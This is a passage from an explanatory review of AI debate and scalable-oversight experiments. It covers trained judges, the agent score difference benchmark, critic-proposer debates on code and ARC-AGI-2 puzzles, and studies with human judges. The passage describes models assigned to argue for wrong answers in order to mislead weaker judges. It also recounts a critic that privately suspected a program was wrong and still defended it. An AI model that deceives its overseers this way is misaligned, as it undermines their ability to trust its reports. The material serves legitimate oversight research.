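A commenter under the post offered another explanation. George had trained the judge on GPT-4o's debates, so it should do best on those and worse on weaker models' debates, which were less familiar. Accuracy would then rise with the debaters' ability even if the quality of their arguments made no difference. George replied that the ratings do not depend on the judge's training, because an untrained judge gives the debaters roughly the same ones. He also expected the trend to hold if a separate judge were trained on each model's debates. The commenter was mainly worried about accuracy, which only the second point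 addresses, and that point is a prediction.

Best-of-4 raised the GPT-3.5 judge's accuracy by two points and GPT-4o mini's by half a point, but both gains are too small to be sure of with 1,000 questions. It did not significantly change the debater's Elo rating.

In one of George's failed experiments, the training debates came from debaters ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and debate did not help. George suspects that the judge learned to ignore the debates. This would make sense if many of the weaker models' debates were uninformative, since a judge trained only to get the answer right gains little from using debates that rarely help. Whether a trained judge uses debates may therefore depend on which training examples the developer chooses.

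Training a judge also requires questions with known answers, which a developer will not have for the problems where supervision matters most. Radhakrishnan planned to address this by training the judge on subjects with an answer key, then stopping its training and testing it on a new subject while the debaters continued to learn. George's test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, so the results give little evidence about whether skill in judging transfers to new subjects.

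### Scoring the incentive to be honest

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, who also wrote the 2024 post on mathematics, return to the mathematics problems with a new measure in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025). They presented the paper as a poster at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The researchers argue that earlier debate experiments do not generalise to other oversight methods, and they want one measure that can compare all of them. Their agent score difference (ASD) is an AI system's average score when it argues for correct answers minus its average score when it argues for wrong ones. They run each question twice, once with the system arguing for the correct answer and once with it arguing for the wrong one. Its score each time depends on the probability the judge assigns to the answer it argued for.

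The experiments use the negative Brier score, a standard way to score probabilities. It adds up the squared errors on both answers and puts a minus sign in front. If the judge gives probability p to the system's answer, the system scores

−(1 − p)² − (1 − p)² = −2(1 − p)².

A score of 0 is perfect and −2 is the worst possible. The invented figures below show how the calculation works for one question.

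| Procedure | Answer the system argues for | Probability the judge gives that answer | System's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Correct | 95% | −0.005 |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 70% | −0.18 |
| Debate | Correct | 80% | −0.08 |
| Debate | Wrong | 20% | −1.28 |

An ASD of zero would mean that lying scores as well as telling the truth, and the highest possible value is 2. The ASD is −0.005 − (−0.18) = 0.175 for consultancy and −0.08 − (−1.28) = 1.20 for debate. Lying lowers a system's score much more in this debate than in this consultancy, where the difference is so small that training the system on the judge's verdicts would give it little reason to be honest.

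Unlike judge accuracy, the ASD does not depend on how often the experimenters assign a consultant the wrong answer, because it directly compares the cases where the assigned answer is right and where it is wrong. It also uses the judge's confidence, whereas accuracy only counts which answer the judge favours. Sudhir and colleagues add that the same approach could work for tasks with no single right answer, as long as each possible output has a value.

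However, the ASD can rise with a judge's confidence even when the verdict stays the same. If a judge assigns the correct answer a probability of 60% before a debate and 95% after it, the ASD rises from 0.4 to 1.8. Readers still need the accuracy figures to know whether debate corrects a judge's mistakes.

### Debaters with a calculator

In the benchmark's first experiment, GPT-4o mini judged 100 GSM8K problems without a calculator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku argued both with and without one, while DeepSeek V3 argued only without one because its tool use was unreliable. The researchers tried debates of two and four turns, with the debaters writing at the same time or one after the other. They also tried four versions of consultancy and what they call propaganda, in which the judge reads one argument for one answer and cannot ask questions.

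| Procedure | ASD | Judge's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 1.235 | −0.238 |
| Propaganda | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.545 to −0.629 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.142 to −0.158 |

The last column is the judge's own Brier score, which takes into account how inclined the system would be to argue for each answer. A judge that gave both answers 50% every time would score −0.5, and GPT-4o mini scored lower than that with consultancy.

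All four versions of debate beat direct answering on both measures, unlike in the 2024 post on the same kind of problem. The gain is modest, since converting the ASD back into probabilities shows that the judge gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81% when answering alone and 84% to 86% after a debate. With only 100 problems, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the authors recommend using more questions. The number of turns made no difference.

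The gap between propaganda and consultancy is odd, because in both the judge hears from only one side. The judge's questions may have given the consultant more chances to mislead the judge, but the instructions also differed. The researchers told the consultant that its only goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct. They gave the propaganda agent the debaters' instructions, which were to make its best case and expect an opponent. This difference in instructions may explain part of consultancy's poor result.

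Sudhir and colleagues also report that debate, unlike consultancy, rewarded honesty more as the debaters became more capable. The ASD rose with the debaters' ability in all four versions of debate, while in consultancy it rose in two versions and fell in the other two. But it rose most steeply under propaganda, where there is no opponent. None of these trends is reliable, because there were only five agents to compare, even counting those with and without a calculator separately.

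These totals combine agents with and without calculators, so they don't show what the calculator added. It may have added little, because the researchers told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the wrong solutions, to avoid arithmetic slips since the debaters would have calculators. They asked instead for conceptual mistakes, such as misreading "4 more than last time" as "last time was 4 more", and a calculator can't settle a dispute about what a sentence means. The researchers suggest trying code execution, web search and formal verification, in which software checks each step of a proof, on problems hard enough for debaters to need these tools.

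## A critic checks a visible answer: code and logic puzzles in 2026

In the mathematics experiments of 2024 and 2025, the debaters defended assigned answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) instead has a model write its own solution and tests whether a critic helps a weaker judge decide if it is correct. The judge saw the whole problem and solution. A critic helped a great deal with three pairs of models and not at all with two others.

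### The proposer, the critic and the judge

One model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reads it and declares whether it agrees. They then write two rounds of speeches, simultaneously in each round, and neither may change position. A weaker model from the same family reads the exchange and labels the solution correct or incorrect. In the open debate of the 2024 nine-dataset study, by contrast, the second debater always had to argue against the first debater's answer.

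The researchers compared four formats, all starting from a solution by the proposer.

| Format | What the judge reads besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Opening-only consultancy | The solution |
| Open consultancy | The solution and the proposer's speeches defending it |
| Opening-only debate | The solution and the critic's opening verdict, with any reasons the critic gave |
| Debate | All of this and the speeches by both sides |

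The most important comparison for testing whether debate adds anything is with opening-only consultancy, because it is closest to a judge working alone. Direct answering is a less useful comparison because it measures whether the judge can solve the problem, while the judge's job is to check someone else's solution, which is usually easier.

The team used two kinds of problem. The first was a set of 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. The second was the 120 visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, and every cell of the answer must be right.

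| Debater | Judge | Problems | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% |

Qwen and gpt-oss are open models from Alibaba and OpenAI, and the numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters. The debaters in the logic experiments failed on more than a third of the puzzles. The best models have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, so newer systems would solve most of the puzzles these debaters missed.

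### Macro-F1

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge who approved everything would look fairly accurate. The researchers therefore scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the labels "correct" and "incorrect". Each label gets its own F1 score:

F1 = 2 × right uses of the label / (2 × right uses of the label + all wrong verdicts).

Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The invented figures below are for 100 solutions, 70 correct and 30 wrong.

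| Judge | Correct solutions approved | Wrong solutions rejected | F1 for "correct" | F1 for "incorrect" | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 70 | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 | 70% |
| Lenient | 65 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 77% |
| Better at spotting errors | 65 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 86% |

From the second judge to the third, accuracy rises by 9 points and macro-F1 by 15. Macro-F1 gains therefore look larger than the accuracy gains in earlier debate studies, and the two are not directly comparable.

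### Gains over consultancy and over the solution alone

The scores below come from *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a forum post about the same experiments. The team rewrote the post in June. Gains are in points, each equal to 0.01 macro-F1.

| Pair | Opening-only consultancy | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain over opening-only consultancy | Gain over open consultancy |
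|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Gemini | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 18.7 | 14.0 |
| Opus | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.2 | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The first three gains over open consultancy are statistically significant. The logic puzzle estimates are imprecise because they are based on 120 tasks. Their 95% confidence intervals are about 6 to 23 points for the Gemini pair and 6 to 26 for the Opus pair. For the last two pairs, the team can rule out gains of more than about three to five points.

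Part of debate's gain over open consultancy for the larger Qwen pair came from the judge's instructions. Elasky and colleagues had originally warned the judge that a proposer's defence of its own code might be biased, and told it to trace the code through an example and reject a program only if it could show a failing input. When they removed this advice, the judge's score rose by 8.2 points with open consultancy but only 1.4 with debate, so debate's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The advice had apparently led the judge to invent faults. In one transcript, it rejected a correct program because one line would corrupt a list in a case that the line above had already excluded. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 the more reliable estimate. They did not repeat the Gemini and Opus experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains might shrink too. For the gpt-oss pair, the simpler prompt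 lowered the score in every format, and debate still gave no gain.

The researchers also counted false positives (wrong solutions the judge approved) and false negatives (correct solutions it rejected). The figures below are percentages of all verdicts, with false positives first.

| Pair | Opening-only consultancy | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
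| Gemini | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |

Compared with open consultancy, debate cut false positives by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left false negatives roughly unchanged. About 26% of the larger Qwen proposer's programs were wrong, which means its judge approved about six in ten of the wrong ones under open consultancy and a third under debate. The team stresses this result because a false positive in training rewards a model for flawed work, while a false negative only withholds a reward the model had earned.

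In the Opus pair, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct solutions when it saw them without any defence, and debate prevented most of these errors. But the judge approved slightly more wrong solutions after a debate (18.5%) than when it read the solution alone (16.0%). Debate reduced false positives only compared with consultancy, in which the proposer's speeches had made the judge too trusting. For the Qwen and Gemini pairs, debate reduced false positives against both baselines.

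### A critic who knows better than the judge

All five debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so a critic could see errors that a proposer of equal ability missed. This advantage cannot explain why debate helped some pairs and not others, because the two debaters whose judges gained nothing also had it.

Elasky and colleagues propose a condition with two parts, both of which must hold. The critic must label solutions more accurately than the judge does without the critic, or the judge has nothing to gain from listening. The judge must also check the critic's claims against the problem instead of repeating them.

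The table below shows the critic's advantage for each pair, calculated from the paper's breakdown of the critics' verdicts.

| Pair | Critic's macro-F1 minus the judge's in opening-only consultancy | Gain from debate over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B | about 19 points | 14.0 points |
| Gemini | about 18 | 14.0 |
| Opus | about 12 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | about 1 | −0.2 |
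| gpt-oss | about −6 | 1.4 |

The three pairs that gained are the three in which the critic was clearly better than the judge. Among those three, a larger advantage did not bring a larger gain.

Another test on the code problems supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. With the original prompt, the judge's score when reading the solution alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, but its score after a debate barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's gain over open consultancy fell to 3.3 points. When the larger judge was also given the simpler prompt, the gain fell to 1.9 points, which is not statistically significant.

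For the larger Qwen pair, the score after a debate seems to depend on the critic and hardly at all on the judge. In all three pairs that gained, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. A developer who wanted only accurate labels could have used the critic's verdict and skipped the judge, which is useful only if it catches the critic's mistakes.

Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall (the share of cases the judge gets right) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping". That seems too strong, since a judge that copied every verdict would score zero whenever the critic was wrong. Some of the difference must also come from the questions, because those that critics get wrong tend to be harder for the judge too. Still, the judge offers weak protection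 against a mistaken critic, since it is right less than half the time in those cases.

### Checking a claim or taking it on trust

The evidence for the second part of the condition comes from transcripts. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own, such as tracing a program or deriving the rule of a puzzle. The table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done such checking.

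| Pair | Opening-only consultancy | Open consultancy | Opening-only debate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The gpt-oss judge did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. The critic seems to have replaced that work, and because it was no better than the judge, it didn't make up for the loss.

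These rates are less reliable than the scores because they come from one model's reading of 51 to 89 code verdicts per format, and no person checked a sample of its reviews. They cover only correct verdicts. A high rate of checking also does not show that the checking determined the verdict. The Qwen3.5-35B judge checked almost every time and still did much worse when the critic was wrong.

The paper's complete transcripts complicate the account. In the example the team chose to show debate working, the task is to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s, where a subtree's size is the number of points in it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points that is 5, because the root's subtree has size 3 and each of its two children adds 1. The Qwen proposer's program rejected only totals below n. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it would print "Yes" and a tree whose total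 is 5.

When the Qwen3.5-35B judge saw only the program, it traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then approved the program. After the debate, it tried three points with a total of 3, found the error and rejected the program.

Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with pointing out the minimum, but in the transcript the critic had declared the program correct and defended it in both of its speeches. The record of its first speech begins with private reasoning, in which it worked out the 2n − 1 minimum and suspected that an input of two points and a total of 2 would break the program. It then recalled its instruction to present its position as correct and argued that the program handled such inputs. In its next speech, the proposer answered "boundary condition concerns", so the other models may have read this reasoning. If so, the judge got its clue from reasoning the critic had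 meant to withhold.

In the team's successful example from ARC-AGI-2, the critic also agreed with a wrong answer. It noticed that the proposer had copied the input grid into two corners of its answer, but dismissed the worry. The judge looked at all five examples, saw that the input appeared only once in each output, and rejected the answer. In both cases the judge overruled two debaters who agreed with each other. The transcripts support the idea that a critic's remarks can show a judge where to look, but the critic doesn't openly expose the wrong answer in either one.

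The failed example comes from the gpt-oss pair. The task is to find how many grid points must be blocked to seal off every point within distance n of the centre. The proposer's program rounds n up to a power of two and multiplies by four, with a special case for n = 0. This matches the three sample answers, but for n = 4 it prints 16 instead of 20.

The critic's opening verdict, the single word "disagree", was right, but its reasons were wrong. In its speeches it attacked a program that multiplies n by four, which nobody had written, and accepted the proposer's faulty formula as correct. The judge correctly pointed out that the critic had misread the code, and then approved the program with 99% confidence. The judge had tested n = 10, for which the program prints 64 instead of the correct 56. It missed the error because it used the proposer's formula to get the expected answer, which also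 came out as 64.

In its summary, the team treats this as a judge ignoring a sound objection, and wrongly states that the program lacks a special case for n = 0. A fairer reading is that the judge checked the critic's claim, found it false, and then accepted the proposer's claim without checking it. The critic was as much at fault as the judge, so the example does not separate the two parts of the condition. The summaries of these cases also draw on the reviewing model's notes, which is another reason to treat the checking rates with caution.

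### Rebuttals and a second consultant

Removing the speeches after the critic's opening verdict made almost no difference. For the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same label with and without the speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. The gpt-oss judge was nearly as stable, at 94%. Only the Qwen3-4B judge's labels changed often. The speeches switched 104 of them from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, without improving the judge's score.

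The 2024 nine-dataset study had likewise found that one round of debate worked about as well as three. A full debate also uses more tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For the larger Qwen pair, it used about 60,000 per problem, compared with 31,000 with the critic's opening alone. Elasky and colleagues suggest that developers who want labels should use a single critique. They leave open whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

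The researchers used the code problems to test whether the judge benefits from any extra text by a stronger model, whichever solution it supports. They added a second consultant, which independently wrote and defended its own solution. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's score rose by 2.1 points, which could easily be chance, and the Qwen3-4B judge's score fell by 5.6 points. Adding another advocate therefore did not replace the benefit of a critic. The experiment did not test whether the judge would have gained as much by using the extra computation for its own checks, and it was not run on the logic puzzles.

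### Two objections from the forum

A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections under the post. The first was that macro-F1 could favour debate even if the judge had learned nothing. Suppose half the solutions are correct and the judge labels them at random. If it approves half of them, each label has an F1 of 0.50, and so does their average, macro-F1. If it approves 90%, the F1 scores are 0.64 for "correct" and 0.17 for "incorrect", and macro-F1 falls to about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so it could score lower than debate even when both sets of verdicts are worthless. The commenter gave the macro-F1 for 90% approval as 0.18, which is close to the score for "incorrect" alone, but the objection still holds with the correct figure.

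Elasky and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in the measure and estimated its size. The judge in the larger Qwen pair approved 86.4% of solutions in consultancy and 79.0% in debate. Random verdicts at those rates would score 0.487 and 0.498, a difference of one point, whereas the measured gain was 14 points.

The error counts are more direct evidence that the judges did not simply become stricter, which would have made them reject more correct solutions along with the wrong ones. In the three pairs that gained, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points and false negatives did not rise. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair, 10.8 for Gemini and 10.9 for Opus, though these gains are smaller than the headline figures suggest. Debate also beat consultancy significantly on Youden's J, the share of correct solutions approved minus the share of wrong ones approved,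 which is zero for random verdicts whatever the approval rate.

The commenter's other, more fundamental objection is that a critic who may agree with the proposer is not an adversary, and that the procedure "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that marks answers with some help. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on two opponents who each gain by exposing the other. In this experiment, both models were told they could win together if the solution was right and the critic said so.

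The authors concede that their debate is collaborative. They chose this design to make the comparison with open consultancy fairer, by giving the critic the same freedom as the consultant. They plan to train models on both this version and the adversarial one. In their proposed scheme, the proposer and critic compete for reward when they disagree. When they agree, they get nothing if they are right, and both lose if they are wrong.

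Given this concession, the results show only that an additional opinion from a strong model, offered more or less in good faith, can improve a weaker judge's labels. They do not show what happens when the critic benefits from deceiving the judge, or when the proposer and critic both benefit from approving bad work. The tree transcript suggests that this format can discourage honesty, since the critic could not change its position after it began to doubt the program.

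### The mathematics results and the limits of five pairs

The original version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* left out mathematics on the grounds that models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could be right about the reasoning and still be marked wrong about the answer. The June rewrite does include olympiad-style problems from three datasets, added after the team corrected many of the answer labels in one of them. The scores are again macro-F1, on 721 to 745 problems per pair.

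| Pair | Opening-only consultancy | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B/35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B/Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes, which brings the total to five out of eight combinations of models and problems. That count compares debate with open consultancy, but on these problems consultancy made all three judges do worse, since they scored lower after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, debate raised the score by about 5 points for the larger Qwen pair, made no difference for gpt-oss and lowered it by 5 points for the smaller Qwen pair. These are the relevant numbers for someone deciding whether to add a critic, and they resemble the weak results of 2024 more than the large gains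 on code and logic.

The proposed condition fits the original five pairs, but the researchers worked it out after seeing the results. There are only ten ways to divide five pairs into three that gain and two that don't, so a measure unrelated to debate would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successes highest. In every pair, the two parts of the condition were either both met or both unmet, so the results don't show whether either part is enough by itself. The three successes were also the most capable pairs, and general ability might explain both the better critics and the more careful judges. The paper presents the condition as a hypothesis and recommends measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample before relying on debate.

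Each judge also came from the same model family as its debaters. Another commenter suggested that a critic may therefore miss the same errors as its judge. The authors thought this likely and said they would test pairs from different families.

The choice of problems also matters. In the same team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, judges approved 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they read only the program. The researchers blamed faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. They later reviewed all 1,140 tasks with the help of several AI models and found defects in 57%. They dropped the dataset for its bad labels, which is a good reason, and dropped others because the models solved nearly everything. But their positive results come from the problems that remained, where a program or a grid is either right or wrong and a critic's objection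 can usually be checked.

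## Human judges who see the same question as a more capable model

The judges in the code and logic experiments were language models, as in almost all the work on debate where the judge sees everything. An influential early experiment put people in the judge's position but included no debate.

### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The model is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the results at the end. The non-experts stand in for people who will one day supervise systems that outperform everyone, and who will have no experts to check their results.

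The team, mostly at Anthropic, simplified the design. They used four-option MMLU exam questions with known answers, so they needed no experts. Participants could talk to an Anthropic chat model but not retrain it. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and another 100 alone.

| Who answered | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% |
| Model alone | 57.2% |
| Model alone, with solved examples and the best of 20 chains of reasoning | 65.6% |
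| People with the model | 75.4% |
| People with the model, combined by a vote weighted by confidence | 78.0% |
| Experts (published estimate) | 90% |

People working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best result alone. But the figures for people come from only four participants. The researchers excluded a fifth, who had scored 84% without the model and so was not really a non-expert. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which helped them learn when to trust the model. Someone supervising a superhuman system would not get that feedback.

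The participants learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They knew less than the model but could often reason better, and the team had chosen MMLU partly because it expected this. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a model's knowledge while correcting its reasoning. It gives little evidence about models that reason better than their supervisors.

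### When people overrule the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the 2022 data and found that participants were less likely to be right on MMLU when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never catches an error, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows.

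Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help less. They recruited 192 people and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that it was right on exactly three of the four. (The paper calls the model GPT-4 in some places and GPT-3.5 in others.) All participants could question the model freely, and half first read two arguments it had written, one for each answer. The team compare these paired arguments to a one-turn debate.

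| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People who only chatted with the model | 69% |
| People who also read both arguments | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

The difference between the two groups of participants was not statistically significant, and neither group beat the model. The participants who read both arguments caught more of the model's errors, although the team had not planned that analysis in advance. However, the probabilities these participants gave for their final answers were less accurate than the other group's.

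People did worse than the model because the right answers they rejected outnumbered the errors they avoided. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model itself had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from what the model told them. But participants also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers.

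Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI system typically did worse than the system alone when the system was better than the people. Looking things up may not help. In another study by Recchia's team, participants checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

### Debates about unfamiliar technology

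Carro and colleagues ran the largest test of debate with human judges and no hidden text. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of claims about each. One claim in each pair was true and the other false. In one pair, the first claim was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded research into them but gave up because they were not viable.

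Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two claims over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Neither copy had a source that the judge lacked. The judges were people recruited online and were not allowed to look anything up. Each judge chose a claim, read one debate and chose again. In the consultancy condition, the judge instead questioned a single copy of Opus 4.5.

Beforehand, participants answered a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers made sure that roughly half the people in each condition had answered it incorrectly. They wrote the false claims to fit this mistaken belief, to test whether debate corrected people who started out misinformed.

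| What the judges did | Number of judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then judged a different claim on the same topic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate before discussing it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

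In the last two rows, the second score was measured after the debate but before the discussion. The groups add up to 493 people, although the paper gives the total as 507.

Carro and colleagues' main result is that the share of judges choosing the true claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. Of the 92 judges, 19 switched from the false claim to the true one and 4 switched the other way. If debate had no effect, switches in either direction would be equally likely. Their test, corrected for multiple comparisons, gives p = 0.028.

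### Comparing 57.6% with a coin flip

The judges improved significantly, but this group alone does not show that people who read a debate do better than chance. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right. If all of them had flipped coins, a score at least that far from 50% would occur about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 47% to 67%.

The judges' starting score was below the roughly 50% expected from people with no knowledge because 45 of them held a mistaken general belief, and the false claim was written to match it, so it looked right to them. These judges started at 20.0%, while the 47 with the correct belief started at 61.7%. After the debate, the misinformed judges scored 44.4% and the others 70.2%. The misinformed judges improved more but were still wrong more often than not.

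But the design cannot fully explain the low start, because the other conditions used the same design and began close to 50%. Misinformed judges in those conditions started at 30% to 38%, compared with 20% for those who read debates. The debate group seems to have started lower partly by chance. This matters because some of the wrong answers were probably guesses, and people who guess wrong will sometimes guess right when asked again, whatever they read in between.

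Combining the three groups that judged the same claim before and after a debate gives a better estimate. Of these 324 people, 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) after it. This time, accuracy after the debate is clearly above 50%, with a confidence interval of roughly 53% to 64%. Debate appears to help people judge these claims, but by about 10 points instead of 16.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. Even the combined groups' final score is only 10 points above that of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, a gap that could be due to chance (p is about 0.11). The difference in confidence is clearer. After consultancy, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while their accuracy slipped. After debate, their confidence rose from 58 to 68 and their accuracy also rose.

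The researchers also asked 89 people to judge a different claim from the one they had seen debated. These people scored 58.4%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that what judges learn from a debate carries over to related questions. The score was not significantly above chance, so such carryover remains only a possibility.

### Several judges instead of one

If single judges are only slightly better than chance, combining their verdicts might help. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted the majority verdict, which was right 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. The gain from voting is about what arithmetic predicts. If three judges are each right with probability p and err independently, their majority is right with probability

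p²(3 − 2p),

which is 62.8% for p = 0.586.

Discussion did not have the same effect. When people discussed the debate with each other, their accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose by about five points. Discussion with two AI models raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Confidence was also useful for deciding which verdicts to keep. When the researchers kept only those with a confidence of at least 75, about 74% were right. A developer could filter verdicts the same way, but raising the threshold to 85 discarded more than 70% of the verdicts and barely improved accuracy.

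### A similar gain on claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of similar size. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed claims about the disease. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim and the judge could question both. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. In another 448 sessions, a single consultant argued an assigned side, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

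The researchers gave the models reference sources to cite, so this is not a clean test of debate with nothing hidden. Part of the gain may come from the content of those sources, as in the hidden-story experiments.

Debate's 10-point lead over consultancy also depends on how often the consultant defended the wrong answer. In the study, judges gave the right verdict about 84% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. If these rates held, a consultant that chose its own side would have to choose correctly about 70% of the time for consultancy to match debate.

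### The same debates with eight model judges

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to eight language models, which first answered without reading anything.

| Judge | Right before | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
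| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma got significantly worse. The researchers conclude that debate helps people but not weaker AI models, and offer two main explanations.

One possible explanation is that the models probably already knew most of the facts from their training, so a debate had little to add. This fits the small changes for the Gemini models. It doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, since Sonnet had as much room to improve as GPT-5.2. Sonnet corrected 5 of its wrong answers and abandoned 17 right ones, whereas GPT-5.2 corrected 13 and abandoned 2.

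The researchers tried to create more room for improvement by instructing the judges to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. This lowered the larger models' starting scores to 50–54%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but made little difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Low starting scores are therefore not enough for debate to help. However, the test is hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so some models may have been role-playing.

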